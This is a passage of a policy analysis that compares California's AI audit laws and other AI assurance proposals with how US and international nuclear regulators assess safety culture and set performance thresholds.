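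The report under AB 1405 is much like the one that Brundage and colleagues describe. It sets out the scope, the results and the evidence for them, any measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, and the limits of the audit, including gaps in what the auditor could see. It must also describe whether the company has adopted its internal safety standards and kept to them. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit met the law's requirements, but the law doesn't require an overall opinion on the company.

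AB 1405 also doesn't define "deficiency" or require auditors to rank deficiencies by severity. At Larkfield, an out-of-date training record and the lack of anyone who can halt a release might appear next to each other in the same list. The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The law's penalties apply only to auditors, whom the state can remove from the registry and refer to the attorney general. If the report shows that a developer broke its own framework, the developer may face a penalty under SB 53, but only if the state finds out.

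### SB 813 and the standard it lost

The other new law, SB 813, lets California designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text on the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The state judges whether they have the expertise and independence to do the work, using criteria it must publish by January 2028. For example, an organisation may not accept payment that depends on the result of its assessment. It must also report to the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on how any particular company did.

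The state therefore has to decide what makes a good verifier but not what makes a good developer. It must convene working groups to help identify standards, which could eventually define a good developer. No company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in California, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Read literally, this makes the audit's existence relevant whatever the auditor found. A court would presumably want to know the findings too, but the law doesn't specify which findings should help or hurt the company.

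The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the result as a voluntary and flexible framework, but the 2025 drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify AI models and withdraw the certificate from any that no longer met the body's requirements. In the earliest of these drafts, a certificate would have given the developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under both drafts, a private body would have had to decide whether a model passed, and its decision would have had legal consequences.

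By June 2026 the bill no longer included the certificates and instead required a state commission to write two standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a "minimum compliance standard" would have covered whether a system met the requirements of state law, and an "advanced safety standard" whether it substantially exceeded them. The advanced standard would have included criteria for whether the level of risk was "appropriate", given the system's purpose, its foreseeable misuse, and the severity and likelihood of possible harms. This is a vague threshold expressed in words, but a public body would have been responsible for making it more precise.

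The final law contains neither standard, and its definition of an audit also changed. In an earlier draft, the auditor assessed whether a system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" necessary to comply with state law. In the final version, the auditor assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance. An auditor can therefore assess a company's controls at length without giving a yes-or-no answer on whether a system meets a requirement.

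Technology trade associations opposed the June version, which may help explain the changes. Legislators who wanted a pass mark would also have had trouble finding one. The committee quotes Anthropic's 2024 argument that working out which standards to test AI systems against would take years of trial and error.

### Blocking a release or disagreeing with the developer

Anthropic has since become more demanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for regulation like that for aircraft in a June 2026 essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quotes. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The authorities would block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety". This requires a pass-or-fail verdict, and therefore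 a threshold.

The policy framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay gives independent evaluators a milder task. They would receive a developer's full risk report and access to its most capable models, then publish a review of whether the report contains adequate information, whether its analysis is rigorous and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They would also say whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims, especially about the overall level of risk in each category.

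Such a review could be very useful, because a developer would find it harder to play down a risk if an expert who had seen the same evidence could contradict the developer in public. But an evaluator can agree or disagree with a developer's estimate without saying whether the developer should release the model. For Amodei's regime to work, a regulator would also have to set the level of risk at which it blocks a release.

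### Audit mandates and the EU's code

Mandatory audits are likely to become more common. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees California's laws as groundwork for later requirements. In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028.

Brundage and colleagues consider a key question for any law of this kind to be which standards auditors should use besides the company's own policies and existing regulations. They don't recommend an answer, though they mention a proposal for governments to set a level of risk that companies must stay below in certain areas and leave private bodies to find efficient ways of doing so. They list SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act and code of practice among the initiatives that address the same kinds of risk as their audits,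 but they found few substantive standards in regulation generally. Companies mostly need some kind of safety and security policy, and jurisdictions differ on how detailed it must be.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a verdict. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks commit to decide whether those risks are acceptable, and to proceed with a model only if they are. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as measurable levels of model ability, and must justify them. So the code requires a threshold and attaches a consequence to it, but two companies with equally dangerous models could follow their own criteria and reach opposite verdicts.

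The table sets these regimes side by side, along with the versions of SB 813 that California abandoned.

| Regime | Where the standard comes from | Form of the verdict | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Company policies, regulations and best practice | Conclusions with an assurance level, reservations and recommendations | Left to boards, customers, insurers and regulators |
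| SB 53 | The developer's own framework, on topics the state prescribes | Compliance or violation; no outside auditor required | Civil penalties |
| AB 1405 | Industry standards where available, and the company's internal standards | A list of deficiencies and possible remedies | None for the developer under this law |
| SB 813, 2025 drafts | The certifying body's requirements | Certified or not | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |
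| SB 813, June 2026 draft | A state commission | Meets the minimum, or substantially exceeds it | No liability for missing a standard alone |
| SB 813 as passed | Metrics and methods proposed by the verifier | An assessment of risk, in no set form | None automatic; a court may consider that an audit took place |
| Anthropic's proposal for evaluators | The developer's own risk report | Published agreement or disagreement with its claims | Public criticism |
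| EU code of practice | The developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Acceptable or not, as the developer determines | The developer doesn't go ahead with the model |

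## How do high-hazard industries judge safety culture?

None of these regimes gives an assessor a way to find out whether a company's staff put safety first when doing so is inconvenient. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had written instructions for this since at least 2009. The 2019 version of its procedure 95003.02 sets out what a team of inspectors should read, whom they should question and what they should watch at a nuclear power plant. The team then judges the plant's safety culture, without giving a score or grade.

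The NRC uses this procedure only at plants whose performance has already declined badly. Those plants must first bring in outside assessors, so the NRC may not need to carry out the whole procedure.

### The plant's own assessment comes first

The parent procedure, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022), has inspectors start by evaluating the outsiders' work. They check that the team included nobody from the plant's operator, that it had experience assessing organisations, and whether its assessment left out any groups of workers. An assessment that covers only the control room, maintenance, engineering and security is incomplete, because human resources, finance and contractors also help shape a site's culture.

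If the outsiders surveyed the whole site in person, they should have aimed for answers from 80% of people. For a survey by post or online, the response rate should typically be 60% to 70%. When fewer people answer, the inspectors check whether the outsiders gathered more information to make up for it. The NRC uses these figures to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and has no such figure for the culture itself.

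The NRC calls its own contribution a "graded" assessment, meaning that how much work it does depends on the quality of the outsiders' work, not that anyone receives a grade. If the outsiders' assessment was sound, inspectors concentrate on what the plant has done about the findings. If the night shift hardly took part, inspectors might interview those workers themselves. The NRC considers doing a full assessment under 95003.02 only if the outsiders' assessment has substantial weaknesses or the NRC has little confidence in the results.

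### Ten traits and a long list of documents

*Safety Culture Common Language* (Keefe, Frahm and colleagues, 2014) sets out the ten traits that the assessors look for: leadership, finding and fixing problems, personal accountability, work processes, continuous learning, an environment for raising concerns, communication about safety, respect at work, a questioning attitude and decision making. The NRC divides leadership into eight attributes, including whether managers spend time in the work areas and whether rewards encourage safe behaviour.

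Assessors choose inspection requirements related to the failures that prompted the inspection, but they must include at least one for every trait. At a plant inspected because of badly maintained pumps, they will therefore also ask about retaliation against people who complain. They decide separately for each failure whether a weak culture contributed to it, rather than assuming it did.

Besides safety policies, the assessors request redacted performance reviews from every department, the basis for managers' pay and bonuses, and a year of minutes from senior management meetings, including budget meetings. They also request any culture assessments from the past five years and the records of the corrective action program, in which a plant logs problems and tracks repairs. They get at least a year of allegations about the site's safety culture from the NRC's own files.

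Assessors can count some of this, such as how often supervisors mention deadlines compared with safety, or what share of performance reviews mention an employee's safety decisions. But they have to disregard low morale unless it contributes significantly to weaknesses in the safety culture, and dislike of a particular manager's style among staff unless it is part of a wider failure of leadership. The NRC wants to know whether people put safety first, which they may well do even if they are unhappy.

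### Asking and watching

The assessors interview about 20% of the workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the plant's failures and about 10% in the other main groups, chosen at random from staff lists. They also interview all department heads and all managers above them. They can use what one person told them only if other evidence supports it.

The sample questions are mostly about things that happened. One set covers whether an employee has the authority to stop work, whether they used it in the past year, how colleagues and managers reacted, and whether they would do it again. An assessor who asked these questions at Larkfield, where only executives keen to sell can stop a release, would probably find the problem within minutes.

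Focus groups last 90 to 120 minutes and bring together people from the same department. If a supervisor joins a group of workers, the assessors ask the supervisor to leave. Focus groups need fewer assessors than individual interviews, but the NRC advises against them for sensitive topics or when participants worry about confidentiality. They are therefore least useful at a plant where people are afraid to speak, and assessors there have to interview staff individually.

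The assessors can judge some traits by watching people work. If observation is their main source of evidence on a trait, they should plan to watch at least 25 activities in a one-week inspection, or around 15 if observation only supplements other methods. They use checklists of no more than 15 items. Before relying on the checklists, they watch several activities together, compare what they recorded and settle any differences in how they understood the items.

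The checklist for decision making covers whether anyone discussed uncertainties and whether the group rejected an option because of its risks. It also includes separate questions about whether there was enough evidence that it was safe to proceed and whether there was enough evidence that it was unsafe. The distinction matters because a group that stops only when someone proves danger has put the burden of proof on the person with the concern. An assessor could use these two questions, almost word for word, at a meeting about releasing an AI model.

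People may behave differently with an inspector in the room, though, and avoid sensitive subjects. An event study partly avoids this problem by reconstructing a past event, such as an operating error or a controversial disciplinary case. The assessors combine interviews, documents and, if possible, observation to learn what led to the event and how the organisation responded. They might find that people stopped reporting problems after a colleague was disciplined. The NRC warns that the results can't be generalised beyond the case, and that people's memories may have changed since.

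### What "valid" and "reliable" mean

At least two assessors have to examine each trait independently, and together they have to use at least two methods. The NRC calls an insight valid if several methods give consistent results, and reliable if several team members get consistent results.

Its definition of "valid" is weaker than the usual one in psychology, where a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. Two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, staff who have learned to assure every visitor that they feel free to speak up will say so in both interviews and focus groups. The rule protects much better against such errors when the methods are likely to fail in different ways, as when an assessor compares the interviews with minutes written before anyone expected an inspection.

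The rule about independent assessors has an advantage over averaging reviewers' grades, as the AI Safety Index does. At a nuclear plant, the lead assessor has to adjust the plan to resolve inconsistencies, perhaps by adding interviews or observing more work. This takes longer, but averaging can't show which of two conflicting opinions is right.

### Three patterns that matter most

Once the evidence is in, the assessors look for consistent results on each trait across methods and assessors. The NRC lists three patterns as being of most concern:

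- Corporate or senior site managers show attitudes and behaviour that are "substantively inconsistent" with what any one of the traits requires.
- A single critical group, such as operations, engineering, maintenance or security, is weak on several traits.
- Most groups at the plant have some weaknesses on several traits.

These are an aggregation rule written in words. A problem with one trait is enough to match the first pattern if it is among senior managers, and good results elsewhere don't cancel it out. The pattern therefore works like a minimum requirement for them. Larkfield, which passed on an average of 70, would very likely match it, because its executives have kept for themselves a power that a safety-minded company would share.

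The patterns use words like "most" and "several" rather than figures, but an assessor can still count weaknesses. The NRC describes each trait in detail but doesn't specify how far a department has to fall short before it has a "weakness". Two teams could therefore follow the rule correctly and still disagree about a plant, if one thinks a few awkward meetings are normal and the other doesn't.

If the evidence supports one of the patterns, the team uses the finding to explain the decline in performance. For example, it might record as a key result that weaknesses in the operations department contributed to problems with reactor safety. The plant doesn't automatically fail because of the finding. Under the parent procedure, inspectors decide separately whether the plant may keep running, and they do so promptly, before the full inspection is finished.

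This division of labour lets the NRC investigate a culture in great detail without defining the lowest acceptable culture. The nuclear safety critic Dave Lochbaum objected in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) that the agency had issued a policy statement on the importance of a positive safety culture but didn't require plant owners to have one.

Afterwards, the NRC checks whether the plant has recorded the weaknesses, chosen adequate remedies and made reasonable progress. Training sessions and changes of staff can help, but the NRC doesn't expect them to change a culture on their own. Some changes may take several years, and inspectors may have to come back to find out whether the remedies worked. "Reasonable progress" is another graded judgment, so a plant doesn't have to reach a set score by a set date.

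### A survey appendix with no pass mark

The appendix on staff surveys in the NRC's procedure gives no cut-off score for safety culture, although surveys produce numbers and a numeric threshold would most naturally appear there. The NRC doesn't run surveys itself, and the appendix helps inspectors evaluate surveys that a plant has run.

Inspectors check whether the survey questions were clear and unbiased, whether the designers tested them first, and whether people give similar answers when asked again. They also check that managers weren't present while staff filled in the survey, and whether differences between departments are too large to be due to chance. The NRC values surveys because they can reach everyone and keep answers anonymous, but warns that they are poor at exploring complicated issues and that statistics can strongly influence managers.

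Under the parent procedure, inspectors also disregard a plant's comparisons with other sites or industries, such as a score above the industry average, unless the plant provides enough information to verify that the comparisons apply.

### Learning from an assessment

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) argues that an assessment designed to find faults and list corrective actions tends to make an organisation defensive, and reveals only the surface of its culture. The aim of a self-assessment is for staff at all levels to learn how their own habits and power relations affect safety.

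The IAEA's methods are much the same as the NRC's, but also include questionnaires. The organisation examines its strengths and weaknesses against an IAEA framework of five characteristics. The process has nine steps, from preparing the organisation to developing and carrying out actions, then drawing lessons and following up. So the IAEA wants organisations to fix problems, but not to treat each one as a separate defect with its own repair.

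A self-assessment like this depends on the organisation wanting to know the answer. The IAEA also sends international experts to plants as Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART), and has guidelines for including an independent safety culture assessment in these visits. OSART teams don't grade a plant overall or give its culture a mark. They make recommendations and suggestions and point out good practices. When a team returns, usually about 18 months later, it classifies each issue as resolved, making satisfactory progress or making insufficient progress.

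### The US industry's three ratings

American nuclear plants monitor their safety culture between outside assessments. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, published a draft guideline for this monitoring in 2009 and a substantially revised version in 2014. Under both, a panel of managers can review evidence such as repair records, inspection reports and employees' concerns, and the site's most senior managers then judge the culture.

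NEI's *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2009) defined three ratings for the senior managers to use:

- **Strength**: the plant has shown positive results that are worth sharing with the industry.
- **Acceptable**: the plant meets expectations, and nothing needs correcting to prevent a decline.
- **Improvement opportunity**: the plant doesn't fully meet expectations.

The line between "acceptable" and "improvement opportunity" is a threshold defined in words, and it is fairly demanding because any shortfall puts a plant below it. But there is no rating for a culture so bad that the plant should stop operating. A slightly confusing procedure and a workforce too frightened to report a leak could both be rated improvement opportunities. Readers would have to learn how serious each problem is from the comments in which managers must explain their ratings.

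The draft asked managers to reach consensus and said their judgment "cannot be removed or quantified". NEI's *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014) kept the three categories but reworded them as strengths, areas found acceptable and opportunities for improvement. It lets each plant decide whether the panel grades individual traits before the senior managers do. It also recommends that panels show trends over 18 months and emphasise their direction "instead of thresholds or 'health bands'".

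NEI made the revision because some plants using the earlier version had concentrated on reviewing data and trends, and it wanted more self-critical discussion of what the data meant. Trends can help managers notice that a culture is getting worse while every indicator still looks acceptable, but a trend alone can't show that a culture is adequate. A plant could improve every quarter for 18 months and still have a poor safety culture at the end.

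Senior managers who rate a culture they largely created have an obvious conflict of interest. NEI relies on outsiders to correct for this, through an external review board, the NRC's inspectors, and a fuller assessment every two years. In the 2009 draft, a routine self-assessment involved 40 to 60 interviews and a team half drawn from the site. For a plant under the NRC's closest scrutiny, the whole team had to come from outside the company and include a behavioural scientist, and it did about twice as many interviews.

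That draft also had assessors score interviews, with a computer updating the results immediately. The team used low scores to decide where to hold more interviews. A score can help assessors decide where to look even if nobody knows what score would be good enough.

### Industries that do give levels

Some nuclear industry bodies use numeric ratings. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US operators founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, sends experienced staff from other plants to evaluate each site roughly every two years. It gives each plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. Its international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), also uses numeric ratings in its peer reviews.

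INPO rates the plant's overall performance, and safety culture is only one part of the evaluation, so nobody can tell from a 2 how good the culture is. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, though company executives see them and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. According to NEI, the NRC can read the evaluations at the plant. A bad rating can thus embarrass a chief executive in front of other chief executives and cost the company money without the public hearing of it. Confidentiality may make staff franker with the reviewers, but it doesn't help people who live near the plant.

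Maturity ladders come closer to rating culture itself. The Dutch Safety Culture Ladder, which began in the rail industry, describes how an organisation behaves at each of five steps. Auditors from a certification body interview staff, visit workplaces and certify the step the company has reached. Clients can require bidders for their contracts to have reached a particular step.

If a client requires step 3, that step becomes a pass mark. The ladder defines step 3, but the client decides that it is enough, perhaps because many bidders have reached it. A company that could lose contracts also has good reason to coach its staff before an audit.

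Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, uses the Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3), which covers safety management as a whole, including culture. Its five levels are ad hoc, managed, standardised, predictable and excellence. For each criterion, inspectors compare their evidence with a written description of each level. They discuss the results with the company, and the regulator has reported some publicly.

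| Scheme | Form of the result | Who mainly sees it |
|---|---|---|
| NRC procedure 95003.02 | Weaknesses by trait and group; three patterns of most concern | The plant and readers of the inspection report |
| NEI guideline | Strength, acceptable or opportunity for improvement | The plant's managers and staff, and the NRC |
| OSART | Recommendations, suggestions and good practices; later, progress on each issue | The plant and its government, and often the public |
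| INPO | Overall plant rating from 1 to 5 | Industry executives and the insurer |
| Safety Culture Ladder | One of five certified steps | Clients |
| RM3 | One of five levels on each criterion | The company and the regulator |

Several industries rate safety culture on a scale. The levels summarise holistic judgments made against written descriptions, much like the letter grades in the AI Safety Index, except that the inspectors have visited the workplace. The steps between levels aren't necessarily equal, and a move from level 2 to level 3 doesn't mean that the risk of an accident has fallen by a known amount.

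### What would carry over to an AI company

Most of the NRC's traits would apply to AI companies with little rewording. An assessor could ask a company's engineers whether they have ever tried to delay a release, read the minutes of the meeting where executives approved the release, and check whether the people who raised concerns were promoted or sidelined. The three patterns would also apply well. The critical groups might be the teams that test models for dangerous abilities, secure them against theft and decide on releases.

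Assessors would have to change how they use observation at AI companies. A nuclear plant has shift handovers and maintenance jobs every day, so an assessor can watch 25 in a week, but an AI company may make only a few major release decisions in a year. For rare activities at a plant, the NRC has its assessors watch whatever happens during the visit. At an AI company, assessors would probably learn more from event studies of recent releases and from the messages staff sent at the time.

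Access is the largest practical obstacle. The NRC licenses nuclear plants, so their operators can't easily refuse to let its inspectors attend meetings or see how managers are paid. California's new laws give AI auditors no comparable power to investigate a company's culture. A developer could agree to such an investigation by contract, as Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level would require, but it would be less likely to agree if it had problems to hide.

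Trained assessors exist, but probably few also know how AI companies work. The IAEA says the skills needed come from psychology, sociology and organisational behaviour, and advises organisations to get outside help with their first assessment. The NRC's assessors need a formal qualification. A mixed team seems feasible, with behavioural scientists leading the interviews and AI researchers explaining which decisions mattered.

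The nuclear industry also took a long time to agree on its list of traits. In 2009, NEI complained that plants usually assessed themselves against INPO's principles while outside assessors used the NRC's, which made the results hard to compare. The common language of 2014 was meant to solve this. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, the IAEA has since developed a harmonised model, which it considers relevant to facilities other than nuclear power plants and plans to use in its independent assessments. AI assessors could adapt one of these lists, but if each writes its own, their results will also be hard to compare.

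AI assessors have much less operating experience to learn from than nuclear assessors do. Nuclear assessors know something about which habits precede trouble because they can study decades of accidents and near misses, and American plants report events to a shared INPO system. After inspectors found serious damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, INPO asked plants to assess their culture every two years. SB 53 requires AI developers to report some safety incidents, and these reports could become the start of a similar record. Until that record is longer, an assessor can say that an AI company lacks a trait that matters at nuclear plants, but will struggle to show how much this raises the risk from its models.

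In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), the policy researcher David Manheim doubts that AI companies have the conditions for safety cultures to grow. He argues that people in AI disagree about which risks deserve priority and lack standard safety practices, and that changing a culture is difficult in any case. The disagreement about risks matters most for an assessor. Everyone at a nuclear plant knows they are trying to prevent a release of radiation. At an AI company, one team may think safety means stopping offensive answers, while another thinks it means keeping control of systems that could copy themselves onto other computers. Both teams could sincerely tell an interviewer that safety comes first.

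AI companies are still worth assessing now, because an assessment could reveal this kind of confusion. But no outside assessor appears to have published a safety culture assessment of an AI developer using methods like the NRC's. The AI Safety Index covers whistleblowing policies, but those policies don't show how companies have treated people who asked to delay a release.

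## Where do nuclear regulators use fixed thresholds?

The NRC assesses a plant's safety culture without giving it a score, but it decides when a plant needs that assessment largely by counting the plant's problems. It assigns each problem one of four colours, and the number of each colour determines how closely it supervises the plant. The NRC relaxed these thresholds in 2015 and again in 2026, so a plant now has to perform worse before anyone must assess its safety culture.

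### Why the NRC stopped grading plants

The NRC once relied on graded judgment to assess whole plants. According to its *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024), after the Three Mile Island accident its staff began grading each plant every 12 to 24 months, at first in seven areas and later in four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. From the late 1980s, senior managers also met to decide which plants belonged on a "Watch List". A plant on the list usually shut down for a year or two to fix its problems, possibly at a cost of $250 million to $500 million.

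Many people thought these decisions were subjective and hard to predict. Regional offices treated similar problems differently, and the head of a region could veto the managers' decision, sometimes against the data. In 1998, NRC staff proposed scoring each inspection finding and comparing the totals with thresholds, but the commissioners who head the agency had concerns about the scoring. The industry proposed objective indicators, each with its own thresholds. The NRC drew on both proposals for the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced the old grades in April 2000.

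The critics mainly wanted the NRC to treat similar plants alike and focus on the most important problems. Thresholds can help with both, but that doesn't mean they detect a bad plant sooner than experienced managers would.

### How a problem gets its colour

The process divides a plant's performance into seven areas, called cornerstones. They include preventing events that could start an accident, keeping emergency equipment working, and security. Every quarter, operators report performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and fixed thresholds determine each indicator's colour. Inspectors examine what the indicators don't cover, and the NRC then assesses how serious each finding is.

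For findings about the reactor itself, the colours correspond to an increase in core damage frequency, which is how often engineers expect an accident that damages the reactor's fuel. The usual bands are:

- **Green**: an increase of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year
- **White**: from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000
- **Yellow**: from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000
- **Red**: more than 1 in 10,000

For example, if a faulty pump raises the expected frequency of core damage from 20 to 25 in a million per year, the increase is 5 in a million and the finding is white. A red finding means the increase alone is at least as large as the core damage limit for US reactor designs.

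These numbers depend on a model of the plant and on estimates of how often equipment and people fail. For radiation protection, emergency planning and security, the NRC relies more on fixed rules than on such models. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, by the head of the NRC's staff (Gavrilas, 2025), reports 84 findings worse than green from 2015 to 2024, 35% of them from inspections in those three areas. So for about a third of the 84 findings, the colour probably wasn't based mainly on a calculated chance of core damage.

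The descriptions of the colours have also changed. Gavrilas described white as "low to moderate" significance and yellow as "substantial". A year later, the NRC's manual described white as "low" and yellow as "moderate".

### From colours to consequences

That manual chapter, the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), contains the Action Matrix, a table that links a plant's results to the NRC's response. The version below is simplified.

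| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does | What happens about safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the operator discovered itself | Routine inspections | No special evaluation |
| 2 | Any other white results | Reviews the operator's account of the causes and its remedies | Inspectors check that the operator considered culture |
| 3 | One yellow | Inspects more broadly | The operator must determine whether its culture contributed; the NRC may request an independent assessment if the operator missed a weakness |
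| 4 | Two or more yellows, or one red | Carries out a large inspection and considers further action | Outsiders assess the culture, and the NRC validates their work or makes its own assessment |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Orders the plant to shut down | As in column 4 |

The NRC uses numeric thresholds to place plants in columns 1 through 4 of its matrix, but no number of findings puts a plant in column 5. It uses that column when it lacks "reasonable assurance" that the operator can or will protect the public, for reasons such as repeated serious violations or managers' continued failure to fix known problems. The NRC therefore makes a holistic judgment about whether a plant may keep operating, which is the closest thing in the matrix to a pass mark.

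Column 4 works like a strict pass with improvements. The plant may keep running, but the NRC records the operator's promises in terms that should be "as clear and objective as possible". The plant stays in the column until inspectors have verified the work, even if no findings remain open. The NRC can then monitor it more closely than usual for up to two years.

The NRC's top staff official can approve a stronger or weaker response than the one in the matrix if that one would be inappropriate. The plant stays in the same column, and the NRC publishes its reasons, so its use of judgment is public.

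Counting findings can produce odd results near a threshold. In one of the manual's examples, a plant resolves a yellow finding partway through the first quarter. In March, inspectors find a new problem, which the NRC later rates yellow. The new finding counts from 1 January, so the two overlap and the plant moves to column 4. If the plant had resolved the first finding in December, it would have been in column 3.

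### One plant under three sets of rules

*Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) reports on an unnamed plant that went through the whole process under the older thresholds. The plant was almost certainly Pilgrim in Massachusetts. Five plants reached column 4 between 2006 and 2021, and Pilgrim was the only one in the NRC's northeastern region.

Two of the plant's performance indicators turned white in the cornerstone for events that could start an accident. At the time, two whites in one cornerstone were enough to put a plant in column 3. The operator failed to deal with the problems adequately within four quarters, which moved the plant to column 4 and led to a full evaluation of its culture. The NRC's inspectors found several weaknesses the operator had missed, though they considered the operator's own evaluation comprehensive. That evaluation described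 why managers at the site and at headquarters had failed to notice and stop the decline.

With the same two white indicators today, the plant would be in column 2. The next table shows how the column has changed for different combinations of results in one cornerstone, excluding white findings that the operator itself discovered.

| Results open at the same time | Before the 2015 change | From the 2015 change to 2026 | Since May 2026 |
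|---|---|---|---|
| One white | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two whites | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Three whites | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| One yellow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two yellows or one red | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The NRC based its 2015 decision on the combined risk of several white findings. Any fixed number of findings is a compromise because, if the risks simply add, it takes ten findings at the bottom of the white band to reach yellow but only two near the top. Three is a reasonable choice between these extremes, though it will be wrong for some plants.

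But two low-risk findings can still have a common cause, such as managers who discourage bad news. McKenna reports that the review team found no sign that anyone had considered this possibility in 2015. Before the change, the NRC checked independently whether culture had contributed to two white findings, but afterwards it only confirmed that the operator had considered the question.

The evidence on whether this did any harm is mixed. Two other plants, Duane Arnold and Point Beach, had entered column 3 under the old rule in 2013. Neither had significant cultural weaknesses or had gone beyond column 2 again by the time of the review, so the stricter rule seems to have brought them little benefit. After the change, two plants that would have met the old criteria for column 3 stayed in column 2 despite an unusual number of findings related to human performance. At least one later reached yellow,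 after three whites in the same cornerstone within four years. The team thought an earlier culture assessment might have prevented some of the later problems, but nobody can test that.

### Counting signs of a weak culture

The NRC can apply a second set of thresholds to plants in columns 1 and 2. Inspectors mark a finding if its main cause lies in one of three "cross-cutting" areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, or employees' willingness to raise safety concerns. They have marked about 80% of green findings.

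Under the NRC's current rules, a site has a "theme" if it receives at least 20 findings in human performance, or 12 in identifying and fixing problems, within 12 months. The NRC counts the findings twice a year. If the same theme appears in three of these assessments in a row, it becomes a "cross-cutting issue", which the NRC must follow up. If the issue is still there at the next assessment, about 18 months after the count first reached the threshold, the regional office may ask the operator for a culture assessment. The office can decide against this if the operator has made reasonable progress.

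For willingness to raise concerns, any one of three things meets the threshold: a finding that affects more than one person, an NRC letter warning that employees may be afraid to speak, or serious enforcement action over discrimination against someone who spoke up. The process is slower because a climate of fear takes time to change. The NRC opens an issue at the fourth consecutive assessment, and it can wait another year before requesting a culture assessment. Low thresholds also don't help much if inspectors rarely record such findings, and McKenna lists only three from routine inspections between 2007 and 2021.

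The other two thresholds used to be much lower. Until 2015, four findings with the same specific cause counted as a theme, and the NRC could open an issue immediately if it doubted that the operator would deal with them. A 2014 review concluded that this left operators too little time to act before the NRC did. It also found no correlation between these issues and a plant's column, and some operators had several issues open for years without doing anything meaningful about them.

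The NRC set the new thresholds by looking for outliers in data from 2009 to 2013. The number of green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, largely because the NRC had changed how it screened out minor problems. The thresholds of 20 and 12 stayed the same, so they became much harder to reach, although nobody had decided that they should.

Gavrilas found that plants had reached a threshold for a theme 18 times since 2015, and that only two cross-cutting issues had followed. The old criterion would have produced 89 themes. Half of those would have lasted only one assessment, which she took as a sign that operators were correcting problems without the NRC's help. Some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high. The counts fit both explanations, because a plant can have fewer findings in a half-year through real improvement or by chance.

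These thresholds may soon become even harder to reach. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* approves a smaller, less frequent inspection of how plants find and fix problems, and new criteria for screening out minor findings. The NRC acknowledges that it will document fewer findings of very low significance, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In January 2026, the commissioners told staff to reconsider the thresholds for themes or propose another objective method, but the manual issued in May still had thresholds of 20 and 12.

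### The 2022 review and management's response

The team whose results McKenna reported spent 2022 examining 15 years of data. It concluded that the NRC's oversight of safety culture was highly effective in column 4, mostly effective in column 3 and only partially effective in columns 1 and 2. The cross-cutting programme was meant to prompt operators to act before performance declined significantly, but had not fully done so.

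In the programme's data, though, plants with many findings were more likely to get worse. Among plants in column 1 with 14 or more human performance findings in a year, 42% moved to a worse column the following year, compared with 18% of the others. Among those with six or more findings about how they identified and fixed problems, 43% moved to a worse column, compared with 17% of the others.

These counts are well below the 20 and 12 needed for a theme. A plant with 14 human performance findings was more than twice as likely to get worse as one with fewer, but it didn't automatically receive a formal notice. But 58% of such plants didn't get worse, so a threshold of 14 would have raised more false alarms than correct ones. The figures also don't prove that culture caused the declines, because inspectors who look harder at a plant may find more minor problems and more serious ones.

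All five plants in column 4 had weaknesses in several traits of safety culture. None had returned to column 3 or 4 after leaving, but this means less because two of the five, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, have since closed. The NRC hadn't done the same assessments at well-performing plants, so it couldn't tell how many of them had similar weaknesses.

Regular assessments would help to answer that. The team proposed assessing every plant every two or three years, as one of three options for inspecting safety culture more broadly. Each assessment would take an estimated 60 to 80 inspection hours. The team also wanted the NRC to train inspectors better and to be able to evaluate safety culture at plants in column 2 when circumstances warranted it.

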